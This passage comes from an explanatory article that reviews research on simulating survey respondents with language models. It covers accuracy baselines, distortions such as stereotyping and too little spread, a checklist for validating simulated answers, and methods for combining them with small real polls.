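A more informative measure is how far a method gets from that simple guess towards people's own consistency:

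(simulation − most common answer) / (retest − most common answer)

In the 2026 results, the interview alone covers half the distance from 59.3 to 79.5, reaching 69.4. Interview and survey answers together cover two thirds of that distance, and demographics alone cover only about 5%.

The ratio can also exceed 1. A resident who is torn about the plan might approve of it on a random 70% of days. Asked twice, this resident gives the same answer with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A simulation that always answers "approve" is right 70% of the time, so its ratio is 0.70/0.58, or about 1.2. People's indecision can therefore raise the score even when the simulation has no more information about them.

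The original figure included 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions, such as whether the person's mother had worked for pay. Without them, the original model's ratio falls slightly, to 0.83.

The result doesn't extend to the games, in which people decided how much real money to share, send or contribute. No simulation that relied on a persona alone predicted these choices better than the average choice would have. Three of the authors founded the company Simile after the study's design, data collection and first analyses.

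### The Columbia digital twins

Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, ran a harder test. They built their twins from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. Researchers from several fields then designed 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or attitudes to hiring by algorithm. They preregistered the studies, publishing their plans in advance. In total, 1,784 of the original respondents took part, and their twins answered the same questions.

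The accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's and the person's answers) / (length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins who also do. A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear match, and 0 means no linear relation.

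| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds because random answers score 0.629. On a seven-point scale, random answers miss by an average of 2.2 points, a model given no information about the person by 1.6, and the full twin by 1.5. Nearly all the improvement over random answers comes from predicting how people in general tend to answer. The difference between the full twin and the demographic twin is small enough to be due to chance.

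Correlation is low because knowing the typical answer doesn't help to tell people apart. Peng and colleagues describe two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, so the accuracy is identical, but only the full twins' answers put the two people in the right order. For one real outcome of this kind, the full persona raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 0.89 to 0.91.

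Park and colleagues report much higher correlations, partly because they calculate them within each person. This measures whether a simulation reproduces the pattern of a person's scores, for example that someone is more agreeable than neurotic. Most people are, so a simulation can do well on this measure with little information about the individual. For the money games, the interview-based simulations had a correlation of 0.48 by this method, but only 0.11 when calculated across people to test whether they predicted who gave more.

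### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which their twins differed from people. One is that the twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Another is stereotyping, since a full twin's answers were on average closer to those of a twin built from demographics alone than to those of the actual person. A third is that the twins were more accurate for some groups, including people with more education and higher incomes.

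The other two distortions concern the content of the answers and could directly mislead a policy analyst. First, the twins had ideological leanings. They trusted other people more than the humans did, were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and minded hiring algorithms and targeted advertising less. Second, they were too rational and too well informed, often showing perfect knowledge where people made mistakes. They did show the human tendency to stick with a default option in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment. Success on famous studies is therefore weak evidence that a simulation will work on a new policy.

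Some of this has improved. In their 2026 revision, Park and colleagues tested for the same distortions. Simulations with both interview and survey answers agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation, built with no personal information, 64% of the time. They also agreed more with the person than with the demographic stereotype, and showed no overall lean to the left or right. But simulations were still less generous than people in a game where players could pay into a common pot. The real participants contributed 74% of their money, and the various simulations contributed between 54% and 61%.

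A newer model is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and did no better than with GPT-4.1. Another difference is that Park and colleagues' personas contained a lot of material close to the survey questions, whereas the Columbia studies introduced new situations. In the Columbia studies, even a conventional statistical model trained on up to 650 other participants' answers to the same question stayed below a correlation of 0.29, which suggests that the 500 answers didn't contain much about the new topics. A proposed policy is usually more like the Columbia case, so the council can expect similarly weak predictions about individuals unless its personas include how residents travel, shop and feel about traffic.

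### Wording and the order of options

People's answers depend on wording too, so a good simulation's answers should change about as much as theirs do. Current simulations' answers tend to change too much. Park and colleagues ran five experiments in which different participants read different versions of a text or task. Even the best-informed simulations that relied on a persona alone exaggerated the effect of the change, typically by a factor of about five. An analyst who tests two descriptions of the car-free plan on simulated residents may therefore find a much larger difference than real residents would show.

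The model may also assume that a change in one detail means others have changed. If one description has a 5-dollar fee for driving into the centre and another has a 15-dollar fee, the model may infer from the higher fee that the city is richer or more congested. Garzón and colleagues cite research showing that vague prompts allow such inferences, so the description should state what stays the same.

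Negative wording may also make predictions less accurate. In *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave three models interviews with staff of after-school programmes and asked them to predict the staff's survey answers about exercise. The errors were larger on negatively worded items. The study included only 19 people, so this result is tentative, but it is easy to test for the problem by asking some simulated residents whether they support the plan and others whether they oppose it, then comparing the answers.

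The order of the options can affect the answers. In 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put questions from an American census survey to 43 language models without personas. The models tended to choose options in particular positions or with particular labels, such as "A". When the researchers corrected for this by shuffling the options, the answers were close to random. Those models are now old, but it takes little effort to ask each question with the options in forward and reverse order and average the results.

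Elaborate instructions seem to matter less. Park and colleagues tried longer reasoning and step-by-step instructions with Claude Opus 5.5, at up to 3.8 times the cost, but accuracy stayed between 72.3% and 72.4%. Zhao and colleagues added five worked examples to their prompts, which helped slightly on multiple-choice questions and hurt slightly on numerical ones.

### Probabilities and repeated runs

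When the model gives probabilities instead of single answers, the estimated share of supporters is the average of the individual probabilities:

share = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

If every resident has a 60% chance of approving, this gives 60%, where single answers could give 100%.

Park and colleagues found that the probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers the model rated as 70% likely were right about 70% of the time. This was true even for demographic personas, but their probabilities were of little use for predicting individuals' answers. On a scale where 0 is no better than quoting the whole sample's percentages for everyone and 1 is perfect, demographic personas scored 0.03, interviews 0.21, and interviews with survey answers 0.28. These scores don't measure how close the resulting totals come to real polls.

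Asking the same simulated person again adds little. When Park and colleagues ran their simulations twice, 95% to 96% of the survey answers were the same, compared with 80% when the real people answered twice, two weeks apart. This consistency doesn't show that the simulated answers are right. A setting called temperature controls how random each answer is. Lowering it to zero raised Peng and colleagues' average correlation only from 0.20 to 0.23.

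### A prompt for a policy question

An analyst who has interviews and earlier survey answers might use the following prompt for the car-free centre. Square brackets mark text to fill in.

> Below are an interview with one real resident of [city] and this person's answers to earlier surveys. Use them as evidence of how the person thinks.
>
> [interview and survey answers]
>
> In May, this resident read the description below and answered one question about it. They had no other information about the plan.
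>
> [the full description that residents received]
>
> The question was "Do you support or oppose closing the city centre to private cars?" The options were strongly support, somewhat support, somewhat oppose, strongly oppose, and don't know.
>
> Estimate the probability that this resident chose each option. Allow for things this person plausibly wouldn't know and mistakes they would plausibly make. Reply with five percentages that add up to 100.

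The opening makes clear that the material is about one real person, which should discourage the model from answering as a typical member of a demographic group. Calling the material evidence matters because it doesn't include the new question, so the model has to infer the answer. The instructions in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) similarly tell the model to use a person's data "as behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy".

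The analyst prompts the model to predict an answer that someone gave on a particular occasion. This gives the model a definite target, and the analyst can later compare the prediction with the real answer. It also reduces the influence of the model's own opinion of car-free centres. The model and the residents are given the same description, which should include the hours, exemptions, costs and bus services so that the model doesn't make them up.

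"Don't know" is an option because real residents will use it and simulated ones tend not to. The sentence about mistakes is meant to offset the model's tendency to be too knowledgeable and sensible, but it may not help much, since there is evidence that instructions change little. The probabilities preserve minority views, and the fixed format lets a program add up the replies.

The analyst should run the prompt for every persona, reversing the order of the options for half of them. One run without the personal material is also worthwhile. If the total barely changes, the interviews have added little to the estimate of overall support, and the council is mostly getting the model's generic estimate of what people think about cars.

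## Checking simulated answers against real survey answers

Researchers have checked simulated answers against real ones from the start. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave a language model written descriptions of thousands of people from the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters, and asked how each had voted. The model's answers matched the real ones about 90% of the time. That year, Santurkar and colleagues found that models' answers were closer to those of some demographic groups than others. In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues reported that simulated answers to the same election survey varied far less than real ones, and that the same prompt gave different results at different times over three months.

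These findings are compatible, because each team tested something different.

### Why a simulation can pass one test and fail another

An analyst can check whether a simulation reproduces the population's overall shares, the spread of answers, the differences between subgroups, and individual people's answers. Suppose a city's residents are split evenly between the inner districts, where 65% approve of the car-free centre, and the outer districts, where 55% do. The table compares three invented simulations of this city.

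| | Overall approval | Inner districts | Outer districts | Residents whose own answer it matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents | 60% | 65% | 55% | – |
| Simulation A | 60% | 65% | 55% | 52.5% |
| Simulation B | 60% | 90% | 30% | 55% |
| Simulation C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Simulation A gets the approval share right in every district but assigns approvals at random within each one. It matches a resident's answer with probability 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545 in the inner districts and 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505 in the outer districts. Simulation C gives everyone the majority answer, so it is 40 points wrong about overall approval, but no simulation that knew only residents' districts could match more individuals. Simulation B gets overall approval right because it is 25 points too high in one half of the city and 25 points too low in the other.

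Yes-or-no questions hide errors in how widely simulated opinions vary. If half of residents rate a plan 1 out of 5 and the other half rate it 5, the average is 3. A simulation in which everyone chooses 3 has the same average, but a council that relied on it would expect residents to be indifferent when they are deeply divided.

Finally, a model can do well on all these tests by repeating poll results from its training data. The analyst therefore has to run the same tests on questions first asked after that data was collected, because a proposed policy is usually newer than the data too.

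### Shares of the whole population

The polling company Verasight has published a series of tests of simulated respondents. It sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but it also reports the cases where simulation did well. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) tried to build the strongest simulated respondents they could. They drew 1,000 demographic profiles of real adults from American census data. They used statistical models fitted to about 15,000 earlier survey respondents to give each profile a likely party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and level of news consumption. The language model GPT-5.4 estimated the probability that each person would choose each answer to 16 questions.

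| Question | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate to vote for in Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Federal deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Likelihood of voting for a third-party candidate | 10.1 |
| The federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |
| All 16 questions | 6.6 |

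A real survey would also give slightly different results if repeated. To allow for this, Morris and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 people from their real data and measured the average difference between these draws and the full results, which they call the sampling floor. For a share near 50%, the floor is theoretically about 1.3 points. The simulation's error was close to the floor on the first two questions but well above it on many others. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

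Party, ideology and past vote explain over 95% of the variation in presidential approval, and pollsters have published thousands of results on it. A question about a car-free centre has neither advantage, so the lower rows of the table are a better guide to the errors a council should expect. The errors may be even larger than those rows show. In an earlier Verasight test, the average error was 14.5 points across 52 questions about health care, education, technology and other topics.

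Some of the error comes from the personas, because the statistical models' estimates of people's politics missed the real totals by about 3.6 points. Morris and colleagues attribute the remaining 3 points to the language model, but that division is rough because errors from the two sources can partly cancel. Prompting the model to reason through each persona step by step reduced the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points, a larger improvement than in Park and colleagues' tests.

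The form of the answer matters too. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared asking models to pick one answer with asking them to give a probability for each option. It tested four models on 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. The models answered as demographic personas based on real respondents, about 100 for each question.

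Chen and colleagues measured the difference between simulated and real shares with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical shares and 1 for shares with no overlap. On the American questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.090 with single answers and 0.011 with probabilities. For a two-option question with a real split of 60 to 40, a score of 0.090 corresponds to a simulated split of about 90 to 10, and 0.011 to about 72 to 28. Chen and colleagues describe a score near 0.011 as essentially the human distribution. That is generous, because a 12-point error could turn a narrow defeat into a comfortable win.

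### The spread of answers

The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from their average. A simple test of spread is to divide the simulated standard deviation by the real one. A ratio well below 1 means the simulated people agree with one another too much. The Columbia twins' answers, for example, varied less than real people's on nearly every outcome.

The Pew Research Center found a related problem when it tested whether digital twins could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated respondents made some answers look nearly universal. If 97% of simulated residents accept a plan that 80% of real ones accept, a council relying on the simulation would miss most of the people who might organise against it.

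The usual cause is missing information. Two retired teachers of the same age and income may disagree about cars because one has a bad hip and the other cycles. If the persona includes neither fact, the model has no basis for predicting different answers from them. Asking the model for probabilities improves the total across respondents but does not supply the missing facts.

Simulations can also underrepresent people who have no opinion. In Verasight's first study, the model GPT-4o-mini predicted answers to a question about loosening zoning rules to allow more homes. It predicted the wrong side would lead, overestimated support for both positions and produced almost no "don't know" answers.

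Too little spread in the simulated answers also makes the results look more certain than they are. The usual margin of error is proportional to the standard deviation, so if simulated answers have half the standard deviation of real ones, the calculated margin is half as wide as it would be for the same number of real people. The results also contain the error that adding more simulated respondents can't remove.

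### Differences between groups

Simulated answers can vary too little overall and still exaggerate the differences between groups. To measure this, Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the variation in answers depends on the group a person belongs to:

η² = Σ n_g (m_g − m)² / Σ (y_i − m)²

Here y_i is one person's answer as a number, m is everyone's average answer, m_g is the average in group g, and n_g is the number of people in that group. Eta squared (η²) is 0 if all groups have the same average and 1 if the members of each group all give the same answer but the groups differ. The stereotyping index is η² for the simulated answers minus η² for the real ones, so a positive index means group membership predicts the simulated answers better than it predicts real people's.

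The clearest case concerns Americans' confidence in the people who run banks. The share with "a great deal" of confidence ranges only from 13% to 24% across the survey's seven political categories, which run from liberal to conservative. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real answers and up to about 67% in simulated ones, which gives an index of about 0.65. For views on whether women should stay at home while men work, political leaning explained about 10% of the real variation and 60% to 69% of the simulated variation.

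Simulated answers can vary too little overall and still exaggerate the differences between political groups, as an invented example shows. Suppose real answers have a variance of 1, of which 0.015 lies between political groups and 0.985 within them. Suppose simulated answers have a variance of 0.5, of which 0.335 lies between groups, giving an η² of 0.335 / 0.5 = 0.67. The simulated answers then have half the variance of the real ones, but the political groups are almost five times as far apart.

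The index can also rise when the groups' averages are correct and only the disagreement within each group shrinks, so an analyst should also look at the gaps between groups. Chen and colleagues measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest share of people at the upper end of the answer scale. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, the typical simulated gap was 2.3 times the real one on the American questions and 2.5 times on the international ones. On one international question, about whether governments or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, the gap between education groups was less than 5 points in the real answers and 74 points in the simulated ones.

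### Choosing the wrong group

Campaigns and businesses often want to know which group holds a view most strongly. Chen and colleagues found that the same model picked the wrong group in 50% of American cases and 72% of international ones. In 28% of the international cases, its simulated groups were at least 25 points apart when the real groups were no more than 10 points apart. For two of the other models, this happened in up to 41% of cases.

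Picking at random would be wrong 50% of the time with two groups and 86% with seven, so a 50% error rate is better than guessing when there are more than two groups. A wrong choice also matters little when the real groups are almost tied.

Sample size is a larger concern. The simulated figures come from about 100 people per question, while the real ones come from the full surveys. If 100 real people were split into seven equal groups and each person had a 20% chance of answering yes, chance alone would typically produce a gap of nearly 30 percentage points between the highest and lowest groups. Small samples also raise η². With seven groups and 100 answers, its expected value is about 6% even if the groups don't differ at all.

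Some of the measured exaggeration may therefore be due to chance, especially since the typical index on the American questions was only between 0.03 and 0.10. Chance cannot explain the results for banks or government responsibility. But researchers would need to compare samples of the same size to find out how often simulations mislead campaigns more than a small real survey would.

### Exaggerated, flattened and reversed

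Pew also found that the simulated answers exaggerated differences between demographic groups. Smith and five colleagues report that the errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Such errors can cancel out in the total, as in Simulation B.

Verasight found the opposite for political parties. Morris and colleagues' simulation made Democrats and Republicans too similar, pulling both towards an even split. Its average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the population as a whole. This problem did not appear for Black voters, young people or college graduates, who also lean clearly to one side.

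The way the team built the personas may explain this. Race, age and education came from real census records, but separate statistical models supplied party, ideology and past vote. If those models worked independently, conservative Democrats who voted for Trump and liberal Republicans who voted against him would be far more common among the personas than among real people. Their answers would pull the results for both parties towards the middle.

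*Necessary for What?* (2026) tested eleven models and found that they reproduced most differences in people's circumstances, which depend closely on income, age and education, but shrank or reversed many differences in attitudes. In real survey answers, for example, Americans of Mexican origin were more likely than those of English origin to call American ancestry important for being truly American. Six of the models reversed this difference. The largest errors concerned religion and ethnic origin.

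An analyst therefore cannot assume that simulated gaps between groups are always too wide and shrink them all by the same amount. In the car-free city, shrinking might improve the estimated difference between drivers and non-drivers but worsen the estimated difference between two religious communities. To learn which residents will object, the council needs real answers from those groups.

### Individuals and baselines

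A model that predicts group averages accurately may still fail to predict individuals' answers. The percentage of individual answers it gets right means little unless compared with a baseline, a simple predictor that uses no language model.

Chen and colleagues' main baseline is a lookup table. They took half of the real respondents and recorded the most common answer among people with each combination of demographics. Where a combination was too rare, they used a broader group. They then used the table to predict the answers of people in the other half and gave the language models the same task.

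On the American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time. The best language model tied with it, and the weakest scored 49.6%. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2% using the same demographic facts. On the international questions, the table scored 38.8%, and every language model scored 11 to 22 points lower.

Giving partial credit for near misses did not change the result. On the international questions, many of which used a scale from 1 to 10, the table missed by an average of 1.74 points and the models by 1.83 to 2.27. Larger models did not solve the problem either. The four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama, are no longer among the strongest, but demographic personas did little better in Park and colleagues' tests with the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. This suggests the personas remain the limiting factor.

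A defender of simulation could object that the comparison is unfair. The lookup table contains thousands of real answers to the exact question the model is tested on, and a council with a new policy has no such answers. A model that predicts less accurately than the table might still be better than anything else the council could consult before running a survey.

This objection is right about new policies, but it does not show that the simulation is accurate enough to use. For a fairer comparison, the council could test the simulation on older questions, such as residents' views on a past parking scheme. It could then compare the simulation's predictions with those of a statistical method that uses residents' answers to other questions but none about parking. If the simulation is no more accurate than that method, the council has no reason to prefer it for individual predictions about the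 car-free centre.

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to demographic prompts. Richer personas made the model more likely to match real answers in Park and colleagues' tests, but they helped the Columbia twins only a little on new topics.

### Questions newer than the model

Old surveys are convenient for testing because the real answers already exist, but a model may score well on them by remembering those answers. In Morris and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 had no information about the American operation in Venezuela, which took place after its training, and the question about it produced the largest error. However, that question asked what people had heard about the news, so it tests how well a model predicts public awareness more than how well it predicts opinions.

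An election provides a stronger test, because nobody knows the result when the model makes its prediction. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 competitive races. The researchers built 1,000 personas for each state, using the 2024 election results and Pew's figures on party membership to make the mix realistic. Five weeks before the vote, they used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to estimate how each persona would vote.

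| | Simulation | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the two parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error is a root-mean-square error. To calculate it, one squares each race's error, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large misses count heavily. It combines the lean that all races share with the variation from race to race:

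(typical error)² = (average lean)² + (variation around that lean)²

After removing the average lean, errors varied by √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6 points, for the simulation and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or about 5 points, for the polls. More than half of the gap in squared error therefore came from the simulation's stronger Republican lean. With only 14 races and a difference of one correctly predicted winner, this is modest evidence that polls are better, though the simulation clearly had some value.

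The model also got the direction of most demographic differences right. Verasight reports a correlation of 0.79 with a real survey of voters, but the simulated differences were too small. The largest errors were among young people, independents and those who had not voted in 2024. These groups have weaker ties to a party, so the model can infer less about their answers from their politics.

Elections suit simulation because past votes predict future ones well, and the analyst can use earlier results to correct the personas. If a city has never considered closing its centre to cars, the analyst has no earlier vote on the question to use.

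### The best results for simulation

Predicting that each person voted for their own party's candidate would probably have come close to the 90% match in Argyle and colleagues' study, one of the most impressive individual results. The study's descriptions of people included party and ideology, and Americans who identify with a party nearly always vote for its presidential candidate.

Digital twins have also done well on questions similar to those in their personas. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), an earlier version of Peng and colleagues' paper, cites a first test of the Twin-2K-500 data in which the twins' accuracy was 72%, or 88% of the accuracy people achieved when they answered the same questions again. According to the paper, however, such evidence came from a narrow set of known experiments and surveys. The twins did much worse in Peng and colleagues' new studies.

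The strongest case for simulation comes from experiments in which researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. In 2024, Hewitt, Ashokkumar, Ghezae and Willer collected 70 such experiments with more than 105,000 American participants. They asked GPT-4 to simulate the participants' answers to each version and used the differences to predict 476 experimental effects. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data because they were unpublished when it was trained.

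This is good evidence that a model can help identify which of several messages will change opinion most. A council could use a model to choose three of twenty descriptions of the car-free plan to test on real residents.

A high correlation is much weaker evidence about the size of the change, because correlation ignores scale. If the real effects of three messages are 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is still 1. GPT-4 did overestimate the effects, as did the simulations in Park and colleagues' later experiments. A model that predicts effects well may also be wrong about the starting level of support. For example, it could correctly predict that mentioning cleaner air raises approval by 3 points while being 15 points wrong about approval itself.

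### A checklist for a simulated survey

Before comparing simulated answers with real ones, researchers should quickly check whether the model gives usable replies. When Chen and colleagues asked for probabilities on the international questions, 85% of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, were unusable. A score calculated only from the remaining 15% would hide how often the model failed.

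An analyst should also check whether irrelevant changes to the prompt affect the answers. Reversing the order of the options changed about 10% of the two Claude models' answers on the American questions, while running the same prompt twice changed only 1% to 3%. Writing the same demographics as a sentence instead of a list changed about 9%. Bisbee and colleagues saw results shift over a few months, so an analyst should repeat the checks whenever the company behind the model updates it.

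The remaining tests need real answers from the same population to questions similar to the planned one. Before seeing the results, the analyst should decide how much error is acceptable. A council that wants only a rough estimate of approval can skip the tests of subgroups and individuals, but it should always run the test on new questions.

| Order | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Count refused and unreadable replies | More than a few per cent, or many more for some groups than for others |
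| 2 | Reverse the options, reword the persona and run the same prompt twice | Irrelevant changes alter many more answers than a simple rerun does |
| 3 | Compare the overall shares with a real survey | The error is well above the sampling floor, or large enough to change the decision |
| 4 | Divide the simulated standard deviation by the real one, and compare the shares of minority and "don't know" answers | The ratio is well below 1, or small groups of answers disappear |
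| 5 | Compare the size and direction of group differences, using equally large samples | Gaps are much wider or narrower than the real ones, or point the wrong way |
| 6 | Predict individuals' answers and compare the score with a lookup table and a statistical model | The simulation does no better than the best baseline |
| 7 | If the aim is to compare messages or versions of a policy, predict the results of real experiments | The predicted effects are in the wrong order, or many times too large |
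| 8 | Repeat the relevant tests on questions written after the model's training ended | Errors are clearly larger than on older questions |

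## Combining simulated answers with real ones

A simulation that is too inaccurate to replace a survey can still make a small survey more precise. Suppose the council can afford to interview only 100 residents about the car-free centre but also has a simulated result. To combine the two, it has to decide how much weight to give the simulation.

### Worth in respondents

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) expresses a simulator's accuracy as a number of real people. A simulator is worth r respondents if its predictions are as accurate, on average, as a poll of r people picked at random.

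The calculation starts with the error of a small poll. Suppose a share θ_k of the population would choose option k. If n random people answer, the expected squared error, added up over the options, is V/n, where

V = Σ θ_k (1 − θ_k)

is the variance of one person's answer. For a question that splits people 60 to 40, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and a poll of 100 people typically misses each share by 4.9 percentage points.

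Let G be the simulator's squared error, added up over the options in the same way. Both V and G are averages over many questions. The simulator is as accurate as r people when G = V/r, so

r = V/G

For example, if a simulator typically misses by 10 points on questions that split people 60 to 40, G is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and r is 0.48/0.02 = 24, so the simulator is worth 24 people. Because the errors are squared, halving the typical miss to 5 points quadruples this to 96 people.

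### Adding a simulator to a small survey

The simplest way to combine the two sources is to count the simulator's prediction as w extra respondents:

estimate = (n x̄ + w c) / (n + w)

Here x̄ is the share among the n real people and c is the simulator's prediction. Chance decides which people the survey reaches, so their sampling error is unrelated to the simulator's error, and the expected squared error of the estimate is

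(nV + w²G) / (n + w)²

Substituting w = r and G = V/r gives an error of (nV + rV)/(n + r)² = V/(n + r). This is the error of a poll of n + r people, and no other weight gives a smaller error.

Suppose 55% of the 100 residents polled approve of the plan, the simulator's estimate is 62%, and that estimate is as informative as a poll of 23 people. The combined estimate is (100 × 55 + 23 × 62)/123, or 56.3%. On average, such estimates are as accurate as a poll of 123 people.

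The council has to estimate r from older questions with known answers, but the estimate doesn't need to be exact. Bang and colleagues show that any weight up to 2r beats ignoring the simulator, and that a weight of 3r increases the expected squared error by at most 12.5%. They also estimated r on some surveys and applied it to others. The estimate was sometimes far off, but adding the simulator still improved on using 5, 20 or 100 real respondents alone in every case they tried.

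These results are averages over a class of questions. The best model in the study was worth more than its average on about three questions in four, but the worst tenth of questions produced half of its total squared error. If the question about the car-free centre is in that tenth, adding the simulator could make the council's estimate worse, and the council couldn't tell from the simulated figure alone.

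### How much current models are worth

Bang and colleagues tested sixteen language models. They asked thirteen directly for the percentage of a population that would choose each answer. The three smallest models were poor at giving sensible percentages, so the researchers prompted each one to answer as a member of the population, then rescaled the probabilities it assigned to the options and used those as the percentages. The test covered 961 questions from seven older survey programmes and 250 from polls conducted in October and early November 2026, after the models' training.

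| Source of the prediction | Worth on older questions | Worth on new polls |
|---|---|---|
| The same share for every option | 4 | 5 |
| Real answers to the same question from another population | 10 | 17 (24 questions only) |
| OLMo-3-7B, the weakest model | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 35 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, the best model | 23 | 49 |
| All sixteen models combined | 25 | 50 |

On the older questions, looking up another country's answer was more accurate than using any of the five open models. The best model was about as accurate as a very small poll.

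The figures for the new polls are probably higher because most of those polls come from the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better. On questions from Afrobarometer, which surveys African countries, the best model was worth only 17 respondents. Memory may also inflate some results, since Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the much-cited General Social Survey but between 13 and 79 on the other six survey programmes.

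Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) had earlier used confidence intervals to address the question in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* They looked for the largest number of simulated answers an analyst could treat as real before the intervals missed the true figure too often. GPT-4o was worth about 58 people on American opinion questions, and no model they tested was worth much more than 20 on school mathematics. Depending on a technical choice, their formula can give anything from about half to twice Bang and colleagues' r, but both methods put the models' worth in the tens of respondents.

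### Why sixteen models are barely better than one

If the sixteen models made unrelated errors, their combined answers to the older questions would be worth 207 respondents, the sum of what each is worth alone. They were worth only 25, even though Bang and colleagues chose the weights using the real answers, which inflates the estimate.

For two equally accurate models whose errors have correlation ρ, averaging them multiplies the worth of one by

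2 / (1 + ρ)

Adding a second model of equal strength doubles the worth of the simulated answers when the two models' errors are unrelated, but adds only 11% when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Among GPT and Claude models of similar strength, the correlation ranged from 0.68 to 0.81. Across all pairs, adding the weaker model to the stronger typically raised its worth by 2.7%, while running the same model twice raised it by 1% to 3%. Bang and colleagues suggest that the models draw on much the same public record and so lack the same information.

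Because models share errors, agreement between them also doesn't show that they are right. Three models might put approval of the car-free centre at 61%, 62% and 63% whether the real figure is 62% or 40%. In Bang and colleagues' data, when the best model missed a share by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. Measured by squared distance, the two models' estimates were almost three times closer to each other than to the truth.

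*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) found the same problem across six models, 60 questions and 12 countries. The models shared 58% of the variation in their errors, which no measure of disagreement between them can detect. But much of this shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled out in comparisons between countries. Disagreement between models was therefore a better warning sign for these comparisons than for single percentages.

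Even for comparisons, disagreement between models was only a weak warning of error. Zerhoudi counted a simulated difference between two countries as invalid if it was more than 10 points off, and excluded cases that were too close to call. Of the rest, 63.7% were invalid. When the fifth of comparisons with the most disagreement were left to human surveys, 54.8% of the remainder were still invalid. A council with several simulated results could reasonably start by checking those on which models disagree, but it would still have to check the others.

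### Anchoring on a known real answer

Shared errors make a second model nearly useless, but they are helpful when the analyst already has a real answer to a related question. Suppose a recent survey found that 48% of residents support higher parking charges. The analyst has the model predict support for both the charges and the car-free centre, then applies the simulated difference to the real figure:

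anchored estimate = θ′ + (c − c′)

Here θ′ is the known real answer, c′ is the simulated answer to the same question, and c is the simulated answer to the new one. If the model gives 57% for the parking charges and 62% for the car-free centre, the anchored estimate is 48 + (62 − 57) = 53%. The model was 9 points too high on parking, so the calculation assumes it is also 9 points too high on the car-free centre. If 55% of residents really approve, anchoring reduces the error from 7 points to 2.

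The error of the anchored estimate is the difference between the model's two errors. If both have the same average squared size G and their correlation is ρ, its expected squared size is G + G − 2ρG, or 2(1 − ρ)G. Anchoring therefore multiplies the simulator's worth by

1 / (2(1 − ρ))

At ρ = 0.8 this is 2.5. At ρ = 0.5 anchoring doesn't improve the estimate, and below that it makes it worse, because the analyst is subtracting an error that has little to do with the new question.

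The method works especially well for subgroups when a survey has already measured the whole population. Bang and colleagues tested it on 246 questions from weekly American polls by The Economist and YouGov, which publish results for twenty groups defined by traits such as age, race and party. The table gives the results for Claude Fable 5.2, expressed as numbers of respondents from the group.

| Prediction for a group | Worth in group respondents |
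|---|---|
| The real overall result, used unchanged for every group | 15 |
| The model's prediction alone | 27 |
| The real overall result plus the simulated difference between the group and everyone | 116 |
| The model's prediction when the prompt includes the real overall result | 163 |

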